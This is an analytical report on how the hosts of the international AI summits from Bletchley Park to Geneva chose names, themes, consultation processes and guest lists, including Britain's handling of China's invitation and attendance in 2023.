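One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the host chose the name or the programme first. If the programme came first, the name only reflects a decision already made. In Seoul the new name and the wider agenda appeared in the same announcement. In France the name came first, at least in public. CSIS noted the "new title" in May 2024, before the French government had indicated an official agenda, and the Washington AI Network advertised Bouverot's July interview as the first to give the official dates and goals. But French officials had already told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics, so they were developing the programme before they announced it.

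The other two cases don't show whether the name or the programme came first. Frey announced the Geneva name when the Swiss theme was not yet public. India was using its name by September 2025, when the government unveiled a logo and seven themes together, as Digital India's *Government of India Unveils the Logo and Key Flagship Initiatives* (2025) records. Only internal papers would show whether a minister picked the word and officials then built a programme around it.

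A more useful test is what happened to the safety work: how many hours leaders spent on severe risks, whether governments agreed anything new about them, and whether anyone followed up on earlier promises. By that test, Seoul changed the summit's name more than its content. It produced the agreement on safety institutes and a promise from 16 companies to publish safety frameworks. The companies also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

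The substance of the Paris summit changed too. CSIS found that many of the companies had written their frameworks by then, but none presented one at the summit, and they used the stage to promote new products. Discussion of severe risks, including the loss of human control over AI, continued mainly at side events. Bouverot had said in July that France wanted to continue the work on testing and take stock of existing commitments, so the change was a bigger retreat than her explanation of the name had suggested.

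The New Delhi summit falls somewhere in between. "Safe & Trusted AI" was one of India's seven themes, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report there. Brookings concluded that safety was still on the agenda as a practical problem of testing and standards, but that the spread of AI had become the main idea.

Governments were also dropping "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. After that, a host that wanted to restore "safety" to the summit's title would have had little encouragement from the two governments that set up the first safety institutes. But South Korea and France had already dropped the word from their summits' titles in the spring of 2024, so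 they can't have been copying either institute.

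## Setting the themes and working groups

A host can decide on its own what its summit will cover, how to divide the subject into tracks, who will run the preparations, whom to consult and how much time each topic gets. The first four hosts mostly used this freedom to widen the agenda. The risks of the most advanced AI were nearly the whole subject at Bletchley Park, and by New Delhi they were part of one of seven themes.

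### The British scope paper

Britain set the narrowest scope of any host. The UK government's introduction to the summit, published in September 2023, limited the subject mainly to frontier AI. It also allowed for some "narrow" systems, which do only one job, because nobody could know how general the riskiest future systems would be. A program that only designs molecules, for example, might still help someone make a poison.

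The government then chose two kinds of risk to focus on, misuse and loss of control. Misuse meant someone might use new AI capabilities for a biological attack or cyberattack, or to interfere with critical systems. Loss of control meant advanced systems might not act on the values and intentions people wanted them to have.

Misinformation, bias and mass automation were outside the main focus. The government denied playing down these problems and argued that they would be better handled through existing international processes and national policies. It pointed to work at the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

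In Tallberg's terms this was agenda exclusion. The British at least named other forums where governments could take the topics, but some of the guests had little or no say there. Kenya and Nigeria came to Bletchley Park but belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD. China is only occasionally invited to meetings of either body and, according to GovAI, does not see them as legitimate forums for global governance.

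The British also set five objectives for the summit:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI
- a way to continue international work on them
- safety measures for individual organisations
- topics for joint research, such as how to evaluate what models can do
- a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good

The organisers limited the event to about 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. The narrow subject made the small guest list easier to defend. A summit on jobs and discrimination, for instance, would have been hard to hold without adding trade unions and civil rights groups to the list.

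### From three themes to seven

President Yoon opened the Seoul summit by saying that it would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity". South Korea added these priorities while keeping Britain's emphasis on safety prominent. CSIS reports that a select group of AI companies used the leaders' session to present the safety measures they had taken.

France reorganised the agenda into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety lost its separate heading and became part of the trust track. CSIS had partly anticipated this in May 2024, when it guessed that safety might become part of the governance discussion. It based the guess on Macron's recent description of an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance.

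A month before the Paris summit, GovAI still called safety work a core component of the trust track. But "trust" can also include privacy, reliable products and whether the public accepts AI at all, so a trust track could have a full programme with very little on loss of control.

The Paris timetable shows the host's priorities more clearly than the list of tracks does. *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025) describes the plan as of ten days before the event. Researchers would spend two days at Saclay, south of Paris, giving diplomats a scientific overview. After a weekend of cultural events, leaders would hold thematic round tables on Monday. Heads of state and government would meet at the Grand Palais on Tuesday, while companies held a business event across town.

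Bello, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, also listed what France was likely to announce. She expected a foundation that would give developing countries open-source AI tools, with 2.5 billion euros over five years, along with 35 projects in areas such as health and climate adaptation and an agreement on AI's environmental impact. The only item on her list about the dangers of general-purpose AI, the subject of the first summit, was the presentation of the International AI Safety Report, which was already public.

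India arranged its themes in two layers. It called its three general aims, People, Progress and Planet, "sutras", a Sanskrit word for threads or guiding principles. It called the seven working themes under them "chakras", or wheels: human capital, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, resilience and efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic development and social good.

| Summit | Themes | Where the risks of advanced AI sat |
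|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it | The main subject |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | One of three themes, with a place in the leaders' session |
| Paris, 2025 | Public interest AI; future of work; innovation and culture; trust in AI; global governance | Part of the trust track |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Three sutras and seven chakras | Mainly under "Safe & Trusted AI", one of the seven chakras |
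| Geneva, 2027 | Prosperity and progress for all; trustworthy, responsible and safe use | Probably under safe use |

The number of themes is a poor guide to how broad a summit is. Bletchley Park concentrated on two risks and Geneva has two priorities, but almost any AI policy would fit under Geneva's.

### Switzerland's two priorities

Switzerland offered to host before deciding what the summit would be about. While India was still preparing its own event, the ministry now leading the Swiss preparations asked the cabinet, the Federal Council, in a discussion paper (UVEK, 2026) whether Switzerland should host and on what conditions. In its June 2025 announcement, the Federal Council mentioned one possible subject, the importance of international law and fundamental rights. In February 2026, Schneider, a vice-director of the Federal Office of Communications, told delegates in India that the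 Swiss had some ideas but had "not yet decided about the focus", and promised to develop it with others (Schneider, 2026, *From New Delhi to Geneva*).

In *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, a speech at a UN event in Geneva on 8 July, Rösti (2026) promised that the organisers would reveal the main priorities that afternoon. The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, formally set the strategic direction on 12 August. Under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", it named two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

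The headline wording no longer mentioned international law and fundamental rights, though both could easily be raised again under trustworthy use. In July, speaking for a coalition of about forty governments, Rösti had called for AI to be "firmly anchored" in human rights, La Télé reported. But a government that wants the summit to discuss surveillance, for example, can no longer cite a priority that explicitly names rights.

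The word "use" may matter more. The British were worried about what the most advanced models could do, including unreleased ones. "Safe use" suggests hospitals, banks and public offices that need to run their existing AI systems properly. It doesn't obviously cover a company testing a dangerous new model in its own laboratory, although the Swiss could read the phrase more broadly.

The Swiss Federal Office of Communications said it had kept the framework open enough to accommodate new developments. That is sensible for a programme that has to stay relevant for ten months in such a fast-moving field, but it also postpones difficult decisions. In September, Rösti spoke at a forum in Bern days after the heads of several global technology companies had called for a slowdown to better understand the threats from AI, according to La Télé's *Rösti veut que le sommet sur l’IA cadre le débat en Suisse*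 (2026). Under the Swiss priorities, ministers in Geneva could discuss a slowdown or avoid the subject.

Rösti's own explanation of the theme emphasised business. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that he assigned innovation mainly to Swiss companies and researchers, and trust to governments and their cooperation. He said the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. La Télé adds that Switzerland wants only "minimal" regulation, so as not to hold back innovation. He was speaking to a largely domestic audience at a business association's event, so he had reason to stress investment.

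The Swiss parliament may push the agenda the other way. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Andrey (2026) called for Geneva to produce an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy, large banks and hazardous substances. He also wants independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models. Andrey, a Green, reports that members from every parliamentary group have filed motions demanding more ambition and the funding to support it, and that the cabinet recommends accepting them. He credits the motions with making the government bolder, though he is assessing his own campaign. Still, a motion that passes both chambers instructs the Swiss government to act, which no foreign government can do.

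### Who runs the preparations

The people a host appoints to negotiate a summit can shape its themes long after the host has announced them. Britain appointed two representatives of the prime minister, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, who negotiated with other governments and the leading AI companies, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, handled the public side and met civil society groups.

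Switzerland has given its delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, a role in the summit's "practical focus" and in finding initiatives for it to launch. The cabinet appointed her at the same meeting at which it set the priorities, so she did not choose them, but they are broad enough to leave her plenty to decide. Her choice of sessions for ministers could determine whether the summit focuses on investment or on dangerous models.

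In *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco proposed working groups that would carry over from one summit to the next, with room to add, merge or drop some. A group on testing models, for example, could then finish a two-year project. The next host would have to accept people and subjects it had not picked, which may be why no host has adopted the idea.

### What consultation changed

The UK government began inviting outside views only after it had published the summit's objectives. The four official events with learned societies and the technology industry took place between 11 and 25 October, the last a week before the summit. In its summary of the consultation, the government counted 24 events in all, with hundreds of participants.

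Participants broadly accepted the risks that the government had chosen, but they also raised most of those it had left out, including deepfakes, disinformation, discrimination, job losses and autonomous weapons. The scope did not change, and the introduction, which the government updated on 31 October, the day before the summit, still focused on misuse and loss of control.

The government said that the views had "helped shape the conversation", but it mostly referred the wider concerns elsewhere. The new AI Safety Institute would look at bias and disinformation as well as more extreme risks, and the summit would consider how AI could serve the public good, which was already one of its five objectives. The participants' request for a single assessment of the evidence on AI risks is more likely to have influenced the summit. Governments commissioned such a report at Bletchley Park, although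 officials may have planned it anyway.

Before the Paris summit, outside groups helped keep safety on the programme. In November 2024, GovAI and the British AI Safety Institute ran a conference under the label "Road to France", where companies gave detailed updates on their safety frameworks. The conference organisers had no power over the main stage in Paris.

The Swiss sought input earlier, three months before they announced their priorities. On 1 April 2026, about 40 people met in Zürich for a roundtable at the government's invitation, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026). Schneider and Markus Reubi, who leads the project at the foreign ministry, moderated it. An online call brought in 55 written submissions, 52 with substantive answers. ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) combined the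 results for a meeting in Bern on 13 April.

ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that works on technology and conflict, warned that this was not a representative survey. The participants came largely from Swiss universities, companies and public bodies, with a few from foreign firms such as Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. Schneider's questions also influenced the answers, because he asked people to start from Switzerland's particular strengths and to suggest tools that Swiss researchers and companies could present. Many of them therefore recommended a summit built around those strengths and tools.

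### The submissions and the August themes

ICT4Peace found the most agreement on five subjects: trustworthy infrastructure, practical tools for governing AI, public understanding and adoption of AI, its implications for human rights and humanitarian work, and help for smaller states that want access to it. The five did not include loss of control over advanced AI, which was half of the British focus in 2023.

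Some of what the submissions asked for fits what the cabinet announced on 12 August. "Prosperity and progress for all" could include access by smaller states, and governance tools fit under trustworthy use. The strongest request in the submissions was for things people could still use after the summit, such as audit templates and pilot projects, instead of another declaration. The cabinet also said it wanted partnerships and initiatives with a lasting impact. The submissions may have influenced the cabinet, but headings this broad would fit almost any set of submissions, and most hosts promise lasting results.

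The two priorities include neither digital sovereignty nor military AI. Yet many respondents wanted open AI models and less dependence on a few dominant providers, and some complained that Switzerland lacked certified computing capacity for private or regulated work. ICT4Peace also recommended considering a separate workstream on human agency, humanitarian law and high-risk uses of AI, including military use and surveillance. The government may have decided that both topics were too divisive, since the roundtable had warned that progress on military AI depends on whether the major powers will engage.

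Some of these subjects reappeared at events before the summit. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) advertised a full-day conference near Lausanne in November as an approved part of the Road to Geneva programme. At another such event, the Bern forum where Rösti spoke in September, the organisers presented plans for a campaign to improve AI skills. Approving a side event is easy for a host and gives people who care about a topic somewhere to discuss it, without committing ministers to an hour on it in June.

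Several participants in the roundtable had asked for openness about how the agenda was set, but the cabinet announced its decision without explaining which suggestions it had taken or why it had passed over others. digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* (2026) told members that the association, as an official partner, could "contribute directly to shaping" the summit. Such a partner probably has more influence than a student who filled in the online form. The Swiss rule against influence by sponsors covers money, so it would not stop a partner from influencing the summit through regular meetings.

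### A narrow or a broad agenda

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, the Oxford memo's first author, made the fullest case for a narrow agenda. She argued that ministers and chief executives already have the G7, the G20, Davos and several UN meetings to attend, and will skip a summit that offers nothing distinctive. The AI summits were distinctive because no other major forum concentrated on the most advanced AI, and each added theme made them more like those other meetings.

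A broad agenda also limits what a summit can achieve. A minister with two days cannot go deeply into five subjects, so either all five get shallow treatment or some get none. Breadth makes it harder for hosts to build on each other's work, because each new host inherits more promises on unrelated topics and cannot follow up on all of them, especially with a small budget. Velasco wanted a framework that set the series' main themes for several years, with few changes from one year to the next.

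Critics of a narrow agenda reply that it leaves out harms people already suffer, as a civil society letter complained about Bletchley Park. A narrow agenda also gives most governments little to do, because only a few countries have companies that build frontier models. At a summit on frontier safety, the others would be discussing products they neither make nor control. A health minister in a poorer country may reasonably care more about whether an AI system works in local languages than about frontier safety. Velasco accepted that a broader agenda brings more attention to important issues and lets people discuss how they are connected. GovAI added that a broader agenda could draw in emerging AI powers like India, although India had already attended the Bletchley Park summit.

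Her point about attention is strongest for leaders, who have a few hours at most. Officials and researchers can work on several tracks at once if the host pays for them. There is also some evidence for her worry about continuity, since the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were not presented on the main stage in Paris. But that is only one case, and France might have favoured investment even with a shorter list of themes.

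Consultation tends to broaden an agenda because the people who reply want their own subjects included. ICT4Peace advised the Swiss to limit themselves to a few workstreams, but it listed five, added AI literacy and changes in work as cross-cutting themes, and made fifteen recommendations. A host that wants a narrow summit has to turn down requests from some of the people it consults, as the British did.

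Governments can also hold the narrow discussion outside the summits. In November 2026 Macron, who had hosted the broad Paris summit, gathered about 50 people in Paris and online, including heads of government and the leaders of major AI laboratories, to talk only about the risks of the most advanced models. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), Macron said they had agreed on better independent assessments of those risks, faster alerts after serious incidents and accountability for developers. This was close to the conversation Britain had wanted in 2023, with about half as many people, and it took place seven months before Geneva. It suggests that a broad summit need not prevent leaders from discussing extreme risks, but that a leader who wants to do so may no longer see the summits as the best place for it.

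## Deciding who is invited

The host of an AI summit decides which governments, companies and civil society groups to invite, and which sessions each guest may attend. An invitation to the summit does not guarantee entry to every session.

Reports often confuse being invited to a summit with attending it, and attending with signing the outcome document. In 2023 China attended the Bletchley Park summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not admitted to every session, so accounts of its role disagree.

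### Britain's invitation to China

Britain at first planned to invite only "like-minded countries" to its summit, the Financial Times reported in September 2023. That description would normally rule out China, which Britain had called a "systemic challenge" in its foreign policy review.

On 19 September, six weeks before the summit, the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China. He explained that Britain could not protect its public from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. The government repeated this sentence in a written answer to the UK Parliament and added that the invitation was in the national interest.

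The argument for inviting China followed from the summit's narrow subject, because a dangerous model built in China could threaten people in Britain as much as one built in California. The host could have left China out of a summit on AI and democracy much more easily.

The government invited China before deciding which meetings its officials would attend. Later that week Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the Financial Times that the government was still "working through" the exact nature of China's participation. He and Cleverly were defending the invitation just after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China. Some Conservative MPs were also attacking the government's broader policy of engagement with China.

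The best-known objection to inviting China came from Liz Truss, who had been prime minister for 49 days the previous autumn. She wrote to Rishi Sunak asking him to reconsider the invitation, which by then would have meant withdrawing it. Her letter emerged on 26 October, five weeks after Cleverly's announcement and six days before the summit. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* reported China's acceptance at about the same time.

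Truss argued that the Chinese government sees AI as a means of state control and a tool for national security. According to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023), she reminded Sunak that Dowden himself had decided in 2020 to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from Britain's 5G networks, and said that decision should have guided the invitations. She also wrote that nobody reasonable expected China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit, as City A.M.'s *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* reported.

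In a speech that morning, before the letter came out, Sunak had already answered that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. He kept to that position afterwards.

Truss's concern about security was stronger than her point about broken promises. The declaration was never going to be binding, so if China ignored it, Britain would be little worse off than if China had never signed. But officials and companies at the summit might discuss what the newest models could do and how to test them, and some MPs asked whether China should hear that. A host can address this concern without withdrawing the invitation by keeping the guest out of the most sensitive meeting.

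China could also have stayed away. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published two days before the summit opened, still treated its attendance as uncertain. The United States had recently tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and a day later President Xi Jinping had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed such barriers. Chatham House also noted that several G7 leaders looked likely to miss the summit, which made China's attendance more important to Britain.

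### The second day at Bletchley Park

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke on the first day. A photograph in the South China Morning Post shows the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, listening to him. That day Dowden told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, so "it might not be appropriate for China to join".

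Britain had apparently decided before the summit which sessions Chinese officials could attend. Asian Lite (2023) reported on 27 October that Britain had invited them to both days, except for one meeting on the second day about the safety and security risks of AI.

The UK government's programme, published in mid-October, listed at least two parallel meetings for the second day. Sunak would bring together a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan met her international counterparts to agree next steps. Sunak's meeting had two sessions, according to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023). In the first, a few governments and the UN would discuss priorities for the next five years, with Japan, South Korea and Singapore joining by video. Company heads, academics and civil society representatives would attend the second to discuss testing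 new models before release.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from this restricted group, lists ten companies, the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain. China was not among them, and Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. When a journalist asked Sunak why Britain had excluded China from the final day, he did not answer directly but said he had achieved what he wanted.

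The next day China's science ministry gave a different account, saying that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the summit's second day. It told reporters to ask the British about the arrangements. A British spokesperson would not comment on individual countries, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023).

Both accounts can be true if Wu was in Donelan's meeting while Sunak's group met in another room. That would fit the programme and the report of 27 October, but it is an inference. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises three ministerial roundtables from that day and names the British ministers who chaired them, but not the governments that took part. Dowden's roundtable covered priorities up to 2028, much the same subject as Sunak's first session, so ministers who were not with Sunak may have had a similar discussion.

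Reuters's account allows other explanations. It described the gathering that Wu attended as "top-level" and said that China had not agreed to the proposal on testing models, which could mean that Britain offered China the text and China refused. It also said that Wu was junior to the other participants that day, so protocol may have kept him out of the photograph. The evidence supports the claims that China did not back the testing statement and that Britain planned to keep China out of one meeting, but not the common claim that Britain shut China out of the whole second day.

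Sunak said afterwards that both those who had opposed inviting China and those who had thought it would never agree to anything were wrong. A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct". Carnegie's president, Tino Cuéllar, had chaired one of the roundtables, so it was not a neutral observer. Julian David, head of the trade association techUK, had also attended. He said he had wondered whether like-minded countries would do better on their own and decided they would not.

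The invitation got China to sign a text about the dangers of frontier AI, but it is much harder to tell whether China then did anything differently at home.

### A limit of about 100 people

Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, said in early October that there would be "around 100 attendees". He expected a rough mix of ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society representatives, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). He attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a focused discussion. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but Clifford said he would invite only companies "building the most powerful models".

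The guest list grew beyond both limits. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees has 27 foreign governments, seven multilateral organisations, 40 industry and related organisations, and 46 academic and civil society bodies, a total of 120 if each is counted once regardless of how many delegates it sent. The government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the final number as about 150 people.

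Several of the companies did not build frontier models. Darktrace sells cybersecurity, Helsing makes defence technology, and Sony is best known for electronics and entertainment. The organisers may have had good reasons for inviting them, but Clifford's rule can't have been the only one they used.

Half of the 40 industry organisations at the summit had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*. UKTN counted 34 technology companies among the 40, 18 of them large and established. The other 16 were start-ups and growing firms, mostly the older and bigger ones.

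Applying Clifford's rule more strictly would probably have made the list more American. Of the ten companies in the testing statement, eight were American. The other two were Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google, and France's Mistral. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent were on the summit list, but neither they nor the Chinese government were in the testing statement.

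### The open letter about who was left out

More than 100 trade unions, civil society organisations and individuals signed an open letter to Sunak calling the summit a "missed opportunity". According to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review*, they complained that the agenda favoured speculative future risks over existing harms, that the organisers had excluded workers, and that big technology companies dominated the event. Two signatories had recently held government positions. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had been interim chair of its data ethics advisory board.

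The official guest list supports the complaint about workers. It includes a trade association, a large philanthropic investor and several defence contractors, but no trade unions. Mary Towers, a policy officer at the Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, described how employers were already using AI to recruit, direct and assess staff. This was outside the main scope of the summit as the government defined it, but people whose managers use AI have some claim to be heard about its safety.

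The complaint about civil society in general is weaker. The list included the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, all known for their work on present-day harms. It also had slightly more academic and civil society bodies than industry ones. Counting organisations can mislead, however, because a chief executive whose company could delay a model's release has more bargaining power than a researcher who has written a good paper about it.

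The government defended its choices. Clifford had already denied wanting to "pull up the drawbridge", and said the companies were there so that others could properly scrutinise the makers of potentially dangerous systems. After the summit, the chair's summary called the discussion "broad and inclusive" and cited the consultation events held beforehand.

Some evidence supports the claim about scrutiny. The organisers kept the press out of the roundtables, but the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, described them to reporters afterwards. According to Computer Weekly, she said the companies' presentations of their safety policies were like "school kids marking their own homework", and that many of the governments, researchers and campaigners in the room had told the companies this was not good enough.

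Yet van Huffelen also wanted trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits, along with more voices from poorer countries. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, reported that the question of whose conversation this was had come up repeatedly at her roundtable. Two people who attended the closed sessions therefore agreed with part of the letter. The earlier events do not fully resolve the letter's complaint either, because speaking at an event in October did not give people a chance to question chief executives in November.

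### How the guest lists grew

South Korea and Britain kept separate sessions for leaders and ministers when they organised the Seoul summit. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the official programme, reserves the leaders' session for "a limited number of participants". The ministers' session the next day was for representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN, along with people from industry, academia and civil society.

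The programme describes these countries as the ones taking part in the International AI Safety Report. This is perhaps the closest the series has come to a membership rule, since a government could point to its work on the report as a reason to be there. Velasco and colleagues count slightly fewer governments in Seoul, the same ones as at Bletchley. The programme's figure may include every country behind the report, some of which may not have attended.

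The text that leaders agreed in Seoul, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2024), names the same participants as the testing statement from Bletchley Park: the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. A government outside Europe and the American alliance system could reasonably have seen this group as the G7 with a few partners added.

The smaller guest list also partly explains why China's name is missing from the Seoul Declaration. The declaration came from the leaders' session, and the organisers had invited China only to the ministers' meeting. GovAI treated the absence as a sign of how hard it was to keep China committed, but the guest list makes it weaker evidence of that. China may also have had objections to the text.

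France invited far more countries, and it began arranging China's participation much earlier than Britain had. President Macron and President Xi confirmed that China would take part in a joint declaration in May 2024, nine months before the Paris summit. Anne Bouverot led talks with officials and academics in Beijing that November. GovAI explains that China's bureaucracy needs more notice than most, but the British had confirmed their invitation only six weeks ahead.

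France also had to keep the United States interested while it courted China, just as a new American president was taking office. GovAI thought this was perhaps the summit's greatest diplomatic challenge. A guest list of 90 makes the problem less conspicuous, because no government can complain that the host singled out its rival for an invitation. But the American and Chinese governments still have to decide whom to send and whether their delegations will appear together.

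India opened the New Delhi summit to the public. According to Brookings, S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's electronics and information technology ministry, said this was a deliberate effort to democratise the event and let more people hear leading thinkers in AI. Governments still had their own plenary session, where the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, spoke.

| Summit | Widest gathering | Smaller sessions |
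|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | About 150 people, with 27 foreign governments and the EU | Ten countries, the EU and ten companies, on safety testing |
| Seoul, 2024 | Ministers from about 30 countries, with the EU, the UN, companies and researchers | The same ten countries and the EU, with selected AI companies |
| Paris, 2025 | About 90 countries and nearly 1,000 people invited | Heads of state and government at the Grand Palais |
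| New Delhi, 2026 | 300,000 people | A governments' plenary, and closed sessions for leaders and company chiefs |

The largest gathering at each summit grew about two-thousandfold between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, but the kinds of people in the smaller sessions hardly changed. Total attendance counts both a visitor to the technology fair in New Delhi and a president in a closed session, so it is a very poor guide to who could affect the result.

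### Small enough to agree, broad enough to count

A small group can usually agree on more. Suppose a host wants a demanding sentence in a declaration, and each government independently has a one-in-twenty chance of finding it unacceptable. Eleven participants will all accept the sentence about 57 per cent of the time. With 29 participants the chance falls to about 23 per cent, and with 90 it is only 1 per cent. Real governments don't decide independently, since allies tend to object together, but a larger group is still less likely to agree, so the host of a large meeting has to weaken the text or give up on unanimity.

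If the host of an AI summit gives up on unanimity, about 85 of the 90 governments in the example would still sign. The trade-off is therefore less severe than it looks, unless the governments that refuse are the most important ones. A text on frontier AI with 85 signatures may achieve little if the United States and China are among the five that refuse.

A broad meeting has more legitimacy, which Velasco and colleagues define as recognition that a summit is fair, representative and entitled to make decisions. People all over the world will use frontier models and bear their risks, including in countries with no say over how companies build them. A sensible rule made by eleven governments may still look to everyone else like "a small club of rich countries making decisions", a common criticism that the memo repeats. Other governments then have less reason to follow it.

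The memo compares four ways of choosing guests. The host can pick them, as happens now, perhaps after consulting the previous and next hosts. This is quick and suits the host's agenda, but the guests may change every year and other governments may suspect favouritism. Governments could instead agree on a fixed membership with published criteria, such as a country's AI capabilities or its regulations. A mix of the two would keep a permanent core of members and let the host invite others. The summit could also admit every country, which would be fairest but probably slowest.

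Velasco and colleagues' two-track plan is close to the blended model. They also wanted leading AI companies in the core group, possibly as observers. Their provisional list shows who a published criterion would include and exclude. All fifteen countries on it, and the EU, had taken part at Bletchley Park, but it left out thirteen of the declaration's signatories, including Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The core group would have had no member from Africa or Latin America.

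The proposed core was also very similar to the leaders' group from the first two summits. It kept all eleven participants and added China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Adding China and India would have mattered, because any serious agreement on frontier AI needs China, and India is the most populous country. But it would also have made agreement harder than it was in Sunak's leaders' meeting.

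The Bletchley Park summit offered a practical compromise, with a general declaration for everyone and a more specific text for a smaller group. The smaller group planned to share test results, where it could do so safely, with other countries where companies would deploy the models, and to help developing countries build their own capacity for testing. Those countries had not attended the meeting where the group made these promises, and had to rely on the group to keep them.

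Inviting only a few governments makes sense for testing, because few have frontier developers on their territory, and those that do may need to discuss secrets with the developers. A small meeting is harder to justify when deciding how much risk is acceptable, because the risk also affects countries that were not invited. A host could reasonably keep the technical meeting small and still ask the wider group what the tests should look for.

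A host's choice of partner can also exclude countries. Velasco and colleagues warned that if the summits relied heavily on the international network of AI safety institutes, countries outside it, such as China, might feel excluded and lose interest. A host could invite China to every meeting and still do most of the useful work through that network.

### Entry and influence

Inviting more people gives newcomers a chance to listen and meet one another. To have influence, they also need to be able to change things such as the agenda, a draft or a funding decision. Velasco and colleagues similarly distinguish countries that attend and observe from those that help negotiate the final text.

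*An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), published by the Washington think tank New America, gives the views of three experts who had attended the summit or followed it closely. Faisal Lalani of the Global Center on AI Governance said that the summit had "certainly made sure to include the Majority World at the table", meaning the poorer countries where most people live. But he wanted those countries to initiate more of the commitments, and eventually to have proportional representation in global institutions. His colleague Nicolás Grossman thought the summit was a missed chance to deal with the deep inequalities to which AI was contributing.

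Laura Kupe, a visiting scholar at New America, was more positive. She had helped to host an official side event where Marsha Caddle, the technology minister of Barbados, gave the main speech, and she saw the same effort to include poorer countries at the summit's highest level, citing South Africa, India, Brazil and Nigeria among the countries that endorsed the declaration. Three of those four had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, so their endorsement is little evidence of what the longer guest list achieved. Barbados is a better example because it had not been at Bletchley Park, but speaking at a side event is a much smaller role than helping to draft a declaration.

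New Delhi was better for making contacts. Brookings describes a side event where two Indian think tanks brought the country's AI leaders together with funders and representatives from Africa and Asia to look at uses and business models. A small country's ministry could leave with a partner or funding, which might be worth more to it than a line in a declaration. Krishnan had promised people access to leading thinkers, and the open halls may well have provided it, but he hadn't promised the young engineers who came a say in anything that governments agreed.

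The summit's focus on spreading AI more widely matched what many poorer countries wanted. But India had chosen that focus months earlier, so the guests who came in February can't have caused it. Those countries may still have influenced the choice if Indian officials listened to them while planning the programme.

India is the clearest case of a guest gaining influence. At Bletchley Park it signed the general declaration but was not in the group that agreed the testing statement. It co-chaired the Paris summit 15 months later and then hosted its own, choosing the themes and guests. Few countries can do the same, because there is only one host at a time and most governments could not afford an event on that scale.

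### The guests in Geneva

The list of governments going to Geneva in June 2027 is not yet known. The Swiss have chosen Palexpo, a large exhibition centre, as the venue, so they will find it hard to blame a short guest list on lack of space, as Clifford partly did. A meeting of a dozen rich countries would also fit poorly with their theme of "prosperity and progress for all".

Taking part in the Swiss consultations gives nobody a right to attend the summit. Switzerland will also have to decide whether to hold a smaller session on the most advanced AI, and whether to invite both the United States and China to it. In 2023, Britain got China to sign the summit declaration and held a meeting without China in the same two days. Switzerland would find that harder to do after choosing a name that, according to its foreign ministry, reflects the country's neutrality.

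## Choosing and drafting the outcome documents

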